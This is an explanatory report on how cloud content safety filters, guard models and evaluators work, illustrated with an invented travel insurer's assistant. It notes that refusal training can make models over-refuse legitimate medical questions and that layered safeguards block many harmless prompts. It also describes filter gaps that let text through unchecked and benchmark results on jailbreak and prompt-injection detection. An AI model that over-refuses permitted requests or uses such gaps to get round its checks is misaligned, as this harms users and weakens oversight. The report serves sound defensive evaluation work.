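# Evaluating AI guardrails: what built-in evaluators and content safety filters can and cannot show

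## What are guardrails, safety filters and evaluators?

A guardrail is a control outside an AI model that checks the model's inputs or outputs while the system runs. The best-known kind is the content safety filter, which classifies text or images by type of harm, usually hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocks or labels anything above a set level. An evaluator scores a system's responses, either in a test or from logs of live use, but does not block them.

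Most organisations that put an AI system into use (deployers) get these tools from a vendor, the company that supplies the model or the cloud platform it runs on. The vendor builds the tools for all its customers, so they do not account for a deployer's product rules or the questions its own customers ask unless the deployer adds them.

The example used throughout is invented but ordinary. A travel insurer wants an assistant on its website to tell customers what their insurance covers, how to file a claim and whom to call from a hospital abroad. It builds the assistant on a large language model, a program that has learned to reply to text by training on a great deal of it. The insurer rents the model through a cloud platform, where filters are on by default, and doesn't change their settings. Before launch, its staff put 500 test questions to the assistant and run the platform's evaluators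 on the answers, and every evaluator returns a pass.

On Foundry, Microsoft's AI platform, each model starts with a default guardrail, so a deployer has filters from the first day without choosing them. For the models that Microsoft's cloud sells directly, only customers with the company's approval can turn the harm filters off.

### The path of one message

Suppose a customer writes that someone stabbed him outside his hotel last night, and asks whether the insurer will pay for the surgery. The insurer's application sends the message to the platform, where an input filter classifies it before any answer comes back. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes this sequence on Amazon's cloud. The platform checks the message against every filter the deployer has configured, running the checks at the same time to reduce delay. If any filter triggers, the customer gets a stock message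 that the deployer chose in advance, and the platform discards the model's work. If none does, the model's answer goes through an output filter. If the answer fails this check, the platform either replaces it with another stock message or masks the sensitive details. Otherwise, the customer gets the answer unchanged.

Google's equivalent, Model Armor, also checks the prompt before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the user. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes a mode that only logs what the service detects and lets the text through. Even in blocking mode, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the application or service that called it has to stop the message.

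A guardrail can act at places called intervention points. A plain question-and-answer assistant has two, the user's input and the final output. For agents, which are AI systems that operate other software, Microsoft lists two more, both still in preview: the tool call, when the agent sends a request to a program or database, and the tool response, when something comes back. If the insurer's assistant looks up the injured man's cover in a customer database, the request is a tool call and the returned record is a tool response, so a filter that checks only the user's input and the final output checks neither.

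Besides filters for violence and hate, AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes filters for topics the deployer rules out, particular words, personal data, and answers that depart from a source document. Its examples include a bank that blocks requests for illegal investment advice and a call centre that removes callers' personal details from summaries. In one of Google's examples, a customer types a credit card number into a service chat and Model Armor blocks the message. The insurer could use several of these filters, but somebody would have to set them up.

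### Refusal training, filters, evaluators and red teaming

When no harmful answer reaches a customer, the model may have refused on its own, without the filter blocking anything. After the main round of training, developers teach models to refuse by showing them examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that human reviewers, or another AI system working from written principles, prefer. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes these methods and a side effect. Models can become so cautious that they refuse legitimate requests, including medical questions, which would be a serious nuisance for a travel insurer.

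Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call changes to the model itself a first line of defence and monitoring and control from outside the model a second. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. If the insurer moves the model to a different host, the model therefore keeps its refusals but may lose the filter, which belongs to the original platform. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against attempts to get round a model's restrictions, points out that an outside filter has an advantage because it can stop such attempts without changing the model's own abilities.

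A single measurement can easily mix the effects of a safety filter with those of the model's own refusal training, as a post on Microsoft's Tech Community site shows. It reports simulated attacks on an application that answers questions from retrieved documents, tested with three small and now old models. No attack succeeded against GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's cloud. The success rate was 2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 12.5% for Hermes 3 3B, both run in Ollama, a program for hosting models oneself. The post attributes the 0% to the platform's filter, which caught many of the attacks, and to the model's refusal training, which stopped the rest. Its author would have expected 0% even without the filter. That may well be right, but the test never ran GPT-4o mini with the filter off, so the result does not show it.

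Microsoft describes three stages at which a deployer can use evaluators: when comparing models to choose one, when testing the finished application before release, and after release. In the last stage, an evaluator can score a sample of live traffic or rerun a fixed test on a schedule to see whether behaviour has drifted. Some of Microsoft's built-in evaluators grade an answer's fluency, its relevance to the question, or whether it is based on the documents the system retrieved, and others grade whether an agent chose the right tool. For safety, Microsoft runs its own hosted language models over the responses and reports a defect rate, the share of tested responses that the evaluator marks as failing. An evaluator on live traffic can look much like a filter on a dashboard, but it scores answers the customer has already received.

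Filters and evaluators can also rely on the same service. Microsoft's guardrails use classification models from Azure AI Content Safety, and its evaluator for copyrighted text also sends responses to that service. If a filter and an evaluator use the same classifier, both can miss whatever it fails to recognise, so a pass from the evaluator is weaker evidence than it appears.

Bengio and colleagues define red teaming as a systematic process in which dedicated individuals or teams look for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent automates this by simulating a hostile user. It passes the responses to the company's safety evaluators and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that succeed. Microsoft acknowledges that the runs represent only adversarial users, that the data is synthetic and that the scoring can raise false alarms,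 so it recommends that people review the results before acting on them. The insurer would learn something from a red-team exercise about customers who want to make the assistant misbehave, but very little about the man in hospital. If its staff wrote its 500 test questions as ordinary enquiries, those questions would show very little about hostile customers.

### Who supplies the tools

A company like the insurer usually gets its filters from a cloud platform, because they come with the hosting. Microsoft, Amazon and Google all sell them, and Google's Model Armor also works with applications on other companies' clouds. The vendor controls the models behind the filters. AWS, for example, periodically updates its models automatically and recommends that customers keep testing. A filter that the insurer tests in March may therefore behave differently in June, even if the insurer hasn't changed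 any settings.

Model makers also supply tools directly. OpenAI hosts a moderation model that developers can call from their own software. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that Anthropic had opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a tool for businesses that detects misuse without keeping the customer's data.

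A deployer can also download a guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, and run it on its own machines. *Opir* (2026), a paper on efficient safety classifiers, reviews the main families, from Meta, Nvidia, Google, IBM and Alibaba. IBM's Granite Guardian checks whether an answer is harmful and whether the retrieved documents support it. Most guard models come with a built-in list of harms. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents two open models that instead apply a policy the developer writes, so the insurer could describe in its own words what its assistant must not say.

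These products vary widely. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of systems that supervise language models, includes hosted services such as Azure AI Content Safety and tools from security specialists such as Lakera and Protect AI. The open models it covers range from 22 million to 120 billion parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. It also includes general-purpose models from OpenAI, which can do the job without special training if they are instructed to say whether a text is harmful. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this approach is simple to set up but adds cost and delay to every check, while a purpose-trained classifier takes longer to develop but usually runs faster and costs less to run.

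None of these suppliers tests the insurer's application just by supplying a tool. Microsoft tells customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations, whether the model comes directly from Microsoft's cloud or from another company.

### Two kinds of error

A filter can flag harmless content (a false positive, or over-blocking) or let harmful content through (a false negative, or a miss). "Positive" here means that the filter judged the content harmful.

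Measuring both requires knowing which messages are harmful. Suppose the insurer takes 10,000 messages that customers sent to its human agents, has staff label each one harmful or harmless, and runs them all through the input filter. The figures below are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful message | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless message | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
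| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it lets through, here 9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%. Even with these rates, 198 of the 278 flagged messages, about 71%, are harmless, because 2% of 9,900 harmless messages is more than 80% of 100 harmful ones. The man with the stab wound could easily be one of the 198, since travel insurance customers write about the assaults, accidents and deaths they have insured against.

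Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This filter gives the right verdict on 97.8% of the messages, but a filter that never flagged anything would score 99%. The two kinds of error need separate rates, because either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) defines a guard as sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. A guard that blocks everything is sound and one that passes everything is permissive, but neither is useful. Real filters fall somewhere between. A deployer can adjust the threshold, the grade at which the filter blocks, but reducing one kind of error this way generally increases the other.

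False positives are also easier to find than misses. The 278 flagged messages appear in a log, where staff can review them and find the false positives. The 20 misses are among the 9,722 messages that the filter let through without an alert. The insurer knows about them only because people labelled the whole set beforehand. Evaluators make the same two kinds of error, so a careful reader at the insurer might have failed some of the 500 test answers that passed.

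Someone still has to decide what to do about the verdicts that filters and evaluators produce. Governance means assigning authority and responsibility for deciding what a system may do, checking that it complies, and acting when it does not. A week before launch, the insurer has every default filter on and a pass from every evaluator. What does it know about the assistant its customers will use?

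## How does a content safety filter work, and what does configuring it change?

If the insurer's platform is Microsoft Foundry, the default filters block text that a classifier grades medium or high for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm, both in customers' messages and in the assistant's answers. They also check for attempts to get round the model's restrictions and for copyrighted text and code. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of the Foundry portal, lists other filters that are off by default. These check for personal data, answers that depart from their source documents, and instructions that outsiders have planted in a document the model reads.

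### From text to verdict

Microsoft uses neural classification models, which are programs trained to sort text into classes. They grade each text as safe, low, medium or high in each of the four harm categories. The filter blocks the text if any grade reaches the threshold for its category. A deployer can set a different threshold for each category and treat customers' messages differently from the assistant's answers.

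The filter can also return its grades to the insurer's application as labels called annotations. Microsoft provides these even for grades that don't lead to a block. An insurer that blocks at medium can therefore count the messages the classifier graded low, and read some of them, to see what a stricter threshold would have stopped.

Changing the threshold changes which messages the filter blocks, but not how the classifier grades them. Even the strictest threshold lets through a harmful message that the classifier grades as safe, because Foundry has no setting that blocks messages with that grade.

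The filter may also check less of a conversation than the model receives. In Foundry's standard chat format, the harm filters check only the user's latest message. Google Cloud's Model Armor checks each prompt and each answer separately, without the conversation history. If a traveller writes that she no longer wants to live, and in her next message asks for the maximum dose of her sleeping tablets, the second message on its own is an ordinary medical question.

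### Fixed categories and written rules

The maker of a small trained classifier chooses its categories before training. Adding a category means collecting new labelled examples and retraining the classifier, which the insurer can't do with a vendor's hosted model. A guard model with a built-in list of harms takes the text and the list as input and generates a verdict, usually with the category. It may handle context better than a small classifier, but its maker still chooses the list.

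Neither is likely to catch an answer that wrongly promises the man with the stab wound that the insurer will pay for his surgery, because such an answer contains no hate, violence or sexual content. A guard model that reads a written policy could catch it, because the insurer can write "do not tell a customer that a claim will be paid" and have the model check every answer against that rule. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way. The insurer can change the rule by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. But the model has to interpret the policy at every check, which takes time and money, and a vague sentence in the policy can lead to inconsistent verdicts.

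Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers a smaller version of the same idea, called denied topics. The deployer names a topic and defines it in ordinary words. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the example of a topic called Financial Advice, defined as giving specific investment advice or financial recommendations. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, a definition can have at most 200 characters in the service's older tier and 1,000 in its newer one, which is enough space to ban promises of payment but not to include the terms of an insurance contract.

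### One message at two thresholds

Microsoft classifies personal experiences of violence without violent intent as low severity, and the injured man's message about the stabbing fits that description. At the default threshold of medium, his message reaches the model and he gets an answer. If the insurer changes the threshold to low, the filter blocks the message even though its severity grade is the same.

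He might then describe the wound in detail, since insurers usually ask for that. Microsoft grades graphic depictions of violence one level higher, so the default setting might block this message. The table adds two messages about self-harm. Its grades are based on a reading of Microsoft's definitions, so the classifier might grade a real message differently.

| Message | Likely grade | Threshold at Low | Threshold at Medium (default) | Threshold at High |
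|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer reports that someone stabbed him | Violence: low | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| He describes the wound in graphic detail | Violence: medium | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |
| A traveller asks for help with thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm: low | Blocks | Passes | Passes |
| Someone asks how to hurt themselves | Self-harm: medium | Blocks | Blocks | Passes |

*Microsoft Foundry Content Safety & Guardrails*, an unofficial guide, recommends the most permissive of the three settings for insurance. That makes sense for violence, because it lets both of the injured man's messages through. For self-harm, it would also pass the last message in the table to the model and rely on the model's refusal training for the response. The insurer can set the two categories separately, using the permissive setting for violence and medium for self-harm. The low setting for self-harm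 would block people who are asking for help.

### When "low" means strict

Anyone at the insurer who sets these thresholds from Microsoft's tables could get them backwards. In June 2026, Microsoft's overview of guardrails labelled the Low threshold the least restrictive and High the most restrictive. These labels are reversed, since the same table correctly stated that Low flags content at low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's page on severity levels still had the mistaken labels on 13 June, though the company may have corrected them since. Its documentation for the older portal already correctly described the setting that filters low, medium and high content as the strictest.

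The effect of the mistake would be easy to miss. An employee who wants injured customers to get through might pick Low, because it is labeled the least restrictive, and block the man who was stabbed. Another who wants to be careful might pick High and let through requests that the default would have stopped. Microsoft's guardrail setup advice has the same problem. The company recommends starting restrictively with higher severity thresholds and then adjusting downward, but on this scale that means starting with the loosest setting.

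The confusion may arise because some settings are named after the severity they catch and others after how much they block. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, learners choose "Highest blocking", which is much harder to misread. In Microsoft's filter settings for AI models that run on Windows computers, "low" is the cautious choice because it returns only content with the lowest severity scores.

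Software between the deployer and the filter can add its own settings. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting applications, sells a gateway that sends text to Microsoft's content safety service. The gateway accepts thresholds of 0, 2, 4 or 6 and defaults to 2, which corresponds to low severity. An insurer that put this gateway in front of its assistant and kept every default would block more than Foundry's default does.

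### Severity and confidence

The same words mean something different again on Bedrock, where filters grade the classifier's confidence that a text belongs to a harm category rather than how serious the harm would be. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines four filter strengths. Low blocks only content classified as harmful with high confidence, while High also blocks content classified as harmful with medium or low confidence. If the insurer moved from Foundry to Bedrock and kept its "High" setting, it would go from the loosest setting to the strictest.

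The records can also be confusing because they use the same labels for two different things. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* lists the fields Bedrock returns for each check, including the classifier's confidence and the filter strength set by the deployer. Both can be NONE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH, so the log can show a blocked message with LOW confidence and HIGH filter strength.

Whether a filter scores severity or confidence affects which messages get through. Google's *Safety settings*, for the company's Gemini models, compares two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability of being unsafe, even though a reader might consider the second more severe. A filter that uses only probability could then block the first sentence and allow the second. A filter that scores severity can allow a clear but mild case that a confidence-based filter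 might block because the classifier is certain.

Google's cloud platform provides both probability and severity scores for Gemini models. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* explains that requests sent through code use both scores by default, while thresholds set in the web console use only probability. Two employees could choose what looks like the same threshold and get different results because one used code and the other used the console.

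### Controls and defaults on the main platforms

Foundry's filters are on by default, but Google leaves the adjustable filters for Gemini 2.5 and later models off, on the grounds that the models' own behaviour is enough for most uses. Google still always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children. Leaving the adjustable filters off may be reasonable for a well-trained model, but it would surprise an insurer that had moved from Foundry and assumed the same kind of filter was running. Google Cloud's page lists the default as "off" in one place and as blocking at medium and above in another.

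The table compares the main controls that Microsoft, AWS and Google Cloud offer. Model Armor is separate from Gemini's own adjustable filters.

| | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Hate, sexual, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
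| What the grade measures | Severity | Confidence | Confidence |
| Strictest setting | Low | High | Low and above |
| At the start | On, blocking at medium | Deployer creates a guardrail and names it in each call | Deployer enables the service and sets its filters |
| Where it checks | User input and output, plus tool calls and tool responses for agents | User input and output | Prompts and responses |
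| Words and topics | Blocklists, including a ready-made profanity list | Exact words and phrases, and topics defined in a sentence | Custom topics |
| Personal data | In preview, off by default | Blocks or masks it | A short basic list, or custom templates |
| Prompt attacks | On for user input, off by default for planted instructions in documents | Optional filter | Optional filter |

A prompt attack is text intended to make a model ignore its developer's instructions or its own restrictions. The planted instructions in Microsoft's column are indirect prompt attacks, in which the attacker is whoever wrote the document.

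Some of these controls can block legitimate questions or miss personal data even when they work as described. Bedrock's word filter uses exact matches, so if the insurer bans competitors' names, the filter also blocks a question from a customer with two policies who names the other insurer and asks which should pay first. Model Armor's basic personal data check covers items such as credit card numbers and US social security numbers, but a European travel insurer would need a custom template for passport numbers.

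The vendors also disagree about how strict a deployer's first settings should be. Microsoft recommends starting with restrictive settings and relaxing them later. Google Cloud recommends setting Model Armor's general harm filters to High, which flags only near-certain violations, and lowering the threshold for a category if protection seems insufficient. It also suggests logging violations without blocking them at first. Google's approach looks better suited to the insurer, whose customers regularly have to write about assaults and deaths, but it only works if somebody reads the log.

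### Scores without a verdict

In June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* announced a way to use Bedrock's classifiers without a fixed guardrail. The developer's program sends a text, specifies which checks to run, and gets back numbers between 0 and 1. The checks cover harm categories, prompt attacks and personal data. The interface never blocks or removes anything, according to AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*. The developer chooses the thresholds and writes the code that applies them.

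AWS's *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows a result with scores of 0.8 for violence and 0.2 for hate. A higher score means a stronger match to the category, so a lower threshold blocks more content. AWS calls this a severity score, although "stronger match" sounds closer to confidence. Developers should probably test what the score measures before relying on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the injured man's message scores 0.6 for violence. A program that blocks at 0.5 would reject it, while one that blocks at 0.8 would let it through. The insurer could also pass the conversation to a claims handler whenever a customer's message scores above 0.5, which would be much better for someone in hospital than a stock refusal. It could then use a strict cut-off for the assistant's own answers.

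The interface suits agents because the developer can run a different check at every step, including before a tool call and after the tool responds. It also gives the developer more ways to make mistakes. For example, if the program logs the classifier's score but has no instruction to block harmful text, that text passes even though the classifier detected it.

### When the settings differ from what the owner believes

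Suppose the insurer sets the violence threshold on its Foundry model to High so that the filter doesn't block injured customers' messages. Another team later turns the assistant into an agent that can look up customers' cover, and gives the agent its own guardrail with violence set to Low. Microsoft uses nearly the same combination as an example. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so the filter again blocks the man who was stabbed, although the model's settings still show the lenient threshold. Without its own guardrail, the agent would have inherited the model's.

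The new guardrail might also leave the agent's tools unchecked. In Microsoft's example, the guardrail has no violence control for tool calls or tool responses, so the platform scans neither. The team would have to select those intervention points, but Microsoft estimates that each one adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. Checking all four in turn could add up to about 400 milliseconds, although a customer may not notice that in a text chat. Microsoft also offers a guided set-up that picks the intervention points based on the deployer's answers to questions about the agent.

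As of June 2026, two other controls, both preview features, could appear in an agent's guardrail without having any effect on the agent. Spotlighting marks text from outside documents so that the model treats it as less trustworthy, and the other feature checks whether answers follow from their source documents. Both still work for a model that uses the same guardrail, so an administrator could test them successfully on the model and wrongly assume that they protect the agent. Foundry's guardrails also apply only to agents built in its own agent service, but agents built elsewhere can still appear in Foundry's control panel.

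Coverage also depends on the type of content. The standard guardrails don't apply to audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images, Microsoft's default filters check only the text. If the insurer used one of those models and the injured man sent a photograph of his wound, the filter would check his message but not the picture.

On Foundry, a developer can override the usual guardrail without changing the main settings, by having a program name a different guardrail in a request. The override applies only to that request. The insurer could therefore review its settings and find no problems while its website uses a different guardrail.

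A similar problem in Bedrock can leave the prompt attack filter checking nothing, even at its strictest setting. With two of Bedrock's methods for calling a model, developers must put tags around the customer's words to separate them from the insurer's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that without these tags, the service doesn't filter prompt attacks.

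Bedrock also leaves older guardrails on older technology. When AWS introduced its Standard tier in June 2025, it assigned existing guardrails to the Classic tier so that their behaviour wouldn't change. In November 2026, customers still had to modify an existing guardrail to move it to Standard, which AWS describes as more robust. Classic supports only English, French and Spanish, and it lacks the newer detection of attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions. An insurer that set up its guardrail in 2024 and has since begun selling in Germany may therefore still have a filter that doesn't support German.

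Keeping the old tier can still be sensible, because Standard requires permission to process text in other cloud regions, which the insurer's privacy rules might restrict, and staff would need to retest the thresholds they tuned on Classic. AWS's choice protects customers from unexpected changes, but customers who do nothing don't get the improvement.

Larger organisations often set a company-wide minimum, and the platforms differ in how they resolve conflicts between it and more local settings. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* describes combining the company's guardrail with the application's and applying the stricter control. On Google's cloud, the more local setting takes precedence. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* gives the example of a folder of projects that requires a filter for malicious web links. If one project in the folder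 sets its own minimum, which requires only a prompt attack filter, the project's minimum applies instead. A project can also disable the inherited minimum. A head of security who knows Amazon's rule might reasonably expect the company's minimum to hold on Google's platform even when a project sets its own.

Some mistakes are hard to overlook. If an administrator enters the wrong identifier for a company-wide guardrail on Bedrock, the safeguards don't apply, but the affected models also stop working, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. With a missing tag or a replaced guardrail, the assistant keeps answering as usual. The insurer can find many of these errors by sending test messages through its actual website, including one that the filter should block and the one from the man with the stab wound, and checking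 whether the results match the settings it thinks it has.

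## How often do filters miss harm or block harmless content?

Some filters and guard models caught every harmful prompt in a published test, and others caught none. The share of harmless prompts they blocked ranged from 0% to 100%. Some tools are better than others, but much of the variation comes from differences in the tests' settings and prompts. An insurer that wants to know how its own filter will behave has to look at how each test was run.

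### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market* compares the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells competing products. Unit 42 finished its tests before 10 March 2025, so the filters may have changed since.

All three platforms ran the same language model, and Unit 42 turned on every content and attack filter at its strictest setting. It then sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones that had got past a model's restrictions in earlier research. The harmless prompts were mainly factual questions, maths problems, code to review and descriptions of images. Some used words such as "kill" innocently.

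| Input filter | Malicious prompts blocked (of 123) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 (53%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Platform 2 | 112 (91%) | 6 (0.6%) |
| Platform 3 | 114 (92%) | 131 (13.1%) |

Platform 2 looks best here. Platform 3 caught only two more malicious prompts, a difference that could easily be chance, and blocked 125 more harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were maths questions. Platform 1 almost never got in an innocent user's way but let through nearly half of the attacks. (Its counts don't quite add up, since Unit 42 reports 65 blocked and 51 missed out of 123.)

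Because Unit 42 used the strictest settings, the results don't show how the platforms behave at their defaults. Platform 3 might block far fewer maths questions at a looser setting. The harmless prompts are also nothing like messages from people who have just been robbed or injured, so the insurer can't tell even from Platform 1's 0.1% how often the filter would block its customers' messages.

The figures for output filters are much less informative. In Unit 42's tests, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 malicious prompts, which left only 14 harmful answers to catch, too few to rank three products. In the main results, the output filters caught two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. With the input filters switched off, they stopped 9 of the 14 on Platform 1, 13 on Platform 2 and 8 on Platform 3. Unit 42 doesn't explain the difference, but the main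 results may count only prompts that had already passed the input filters.

### A newer test of named platforms

In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested attack detectors from Microsoft, AWS and Google. They work at Highflame and included its rival detector in the comparison. The test used 210 attacks that ran over several messages and 800 harmless conversations. The last column of the table gives each tool's precision, the share of flagged conversations that were attacks.

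| Tool | Attacks caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| DeepContext (Highflame) | 83% | 86% |
| Google Model Armor | 54% | 63% |
| AWS prompt attack filter | 40% | 36% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 11% | 62% |

These figures imply that Model Armor wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless conversations, AWS about 19% and Azure about 2%. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute Azure's low detection rate to checking each message separately. This is plausible because some platform filters process only a small part of a conversation, but the test doesn't isolate the cause.

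A second test in the same paper used single requests. Model Armor caught 96% of the harmful ones, AWS 4% and Azure none. These were plain harmful requests, whereas Azure's Prompt Shield looks for attempts to manipulate a model. Microsoft uses separate filters for harmful content. Unit 42 turned everything on, which gives a fairer picture of a whole platform. Still, a deployer that turned on only the attack detector and thought it covered harmful content would be making a serious mistake.

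### Published attacks against the whole pipeline

Much research on attacks tests the model alone, although real applications often filter both the prompt and the model's answer. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested models and filters together. They collected 417 harmful prompts, paired each with a harmless prompt on the same topic, and ran ten published attack techniques against seven language models. An attempt passed a filter only if the filter missed both the prompt and the model's answer.

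Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one of the six filters. This is the strongest evidence for filters, because it suggests that the success rates in attack papers overstate the danger to an application with a good filter. The best practical detector was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter. When they attacked GPT-4o with eight of the techniques, o3 missed at most 4% of the attempts with each. Some of the missed attempts probably did no harm, since GPT-4o may have refused them.

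But a deployer often runs only one filter and must choose it before knowing which attacks it will face. On the same eight techniques, Meta's Llama Guard missed between 3% and 48% of attempts, and OpenAI's moderation service missed between 23% and 50%. Most of the techniques targeted models rather than filters. Attackers who know about a filter can adapt to it, and the study provides little evidence of how well the filters would work against such attacks.

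Xin and colleagues also measured what each filter did with ordinary prompts, without any attack technique applied.

| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged | Matched harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard, another Meta model, stopped nearly every attack in the study because it flagged almost everything. The finding that "at least one filter" detects an attack means very little if PromptGuard counts as that filter. The evidence for filters therefore comes mainly from o3 and Llama Guard. o3 wrongly flagged one in seven harmless prompts and took about seven seconds per sample, while Llama Guard took about 0.03 seconds. Llama Guard seems the more sensible choice for a customer service chat, even though it misses more.

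### Harmless messages that resemble harmful ones

The matched prompts in that study are a hard test because each shares a topic, and often several words, with a harmful request. The filters wrongly flagged requests for a history of bomb technology and for a poem about the Holocaust. Most errors concerned physical harm, followed by privacy and sexual content. The case of the man with the stab wound is closer to these prompts than to Unit 42's maths questions.

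The choice of harmless prompts can greatly change a filter's measured false positive rate. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a paper on a new defence, reports a rate of 0.6% for PromptGuard, compared with the 100% above. It also reports 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. Either PromptGuard figure alone would mislead someone choosing a filter. The prompts may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies may have used different versions of PromptGuard or read its output differently.

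In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 everyday instructions (1.4%). It also rejected 22 of 1,000 prompts (2.2%) from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests designed to provoke refusals. Even at the lower rate, an insurer handling 100,000 messages a month would block about 1,400 harmless ones.

Individual words can also cause filters to flag harmless content. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words that often appear in attempts to manipulate a model. IBM's Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard went from none to 3.54%, which is only four prompts, but the pattern makes sense. A traveller who writes "attacked", "knife" and "blood" in one message may face a similar problem, although the test did not focus on words associated with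 violence.

Adding safeguards can also increase false positives. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) counted every harmless prompt that went unanswered, whether a filter blocked it or the model refused it. With no effective safeguard, the model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts matched to harmful ones. Adding a guard model raised this to 26%. Among six other safeguards, the strictest left 39% of the prompts unanswered on its own, and 56% went unanswered under at least one of the six. A company that blocks a message whenever any safeguard flags it would therefore block close to 56% of harmless prompts this difficult.

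### New prompts and contaminated tests

Public test questions can also end up in a guard model's training data, because developers train these models on large collections of prompts. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can recognise a test question from its training data and still miss a new one with the same intent.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public sources and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B got 91.0% of the public prompts right and 33.8% of the new ones. Every model with results for both sets did worse on the new prompts.

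Some of that difference comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a guard model that rarely flags anything scores better on the public set. Llama Guard 3 8B's score fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's totals imply that it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. By the same calculation, the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3Guard caught fell from about 91% to about 30%, so its drop is large even without the effect of the mix.

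Contamination could explain that drop, but so could the new prompts. Young designed them to present harmful requests in ordinary professional language, which makes them harder to recognise. One example is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Many readers would consider that question reasonable, and a guard model that let it through might be right to do so. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination.

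Young suggests choosing models with a small gap between the two scores, such as Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, whose score fell by only 6.5 points. This seems like poor advice on its own, because a model can have a small gap by doing badly on both sets. Granite Guardian got just under half of the new prompts right and only 65.7% of the harmless ones. In 11.1% of its responses, it also answered the prompt instead of classifying it, sometimes producing the harmful content it was supposed to detect.

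Other papers provide more direct evidence of contamination. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, compares the classifier's training data with six public tests before reporting any scores. The training data contained 899 of one test's 900 prompts and 765 of the 900 in its adversarial version, so the paper excludes both. The comparison looked only for matching text, so it would have missed reworded prompts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares fifteen guard models, including its developers' own, and discloses that the developers' training data overlaps with four of the test sets by at least 3% to 27%, which lets readers discount the affected scores.

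A sudden drop on a new test is weaker evidence. In *GuardNet* (2026), a detector from the security company Protect AI got a perfect score on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and zero on one it had not seen. The paper treats this as a sign of memorisation. But the unseen benchmark consisted of plain harmful and harmless requests, while the detector is designed to find attempts to manipulate a model. As with Azure's zero, the test may not have measured what the tool was built to do.

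In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), all at Microsoft, warn that benchmark scores may poorly predict how a filter performs on real traffic. They ran three guard models on 13 public datasets. On average across the datasets, the models wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of harmless items and missed 46% to 59% of harmful ones. Several datasets tested for instructions planted in documents, which not every guard model is built to catch, so these miss rates may overstate how much a filter would miss if it only had to handle hate or violence.

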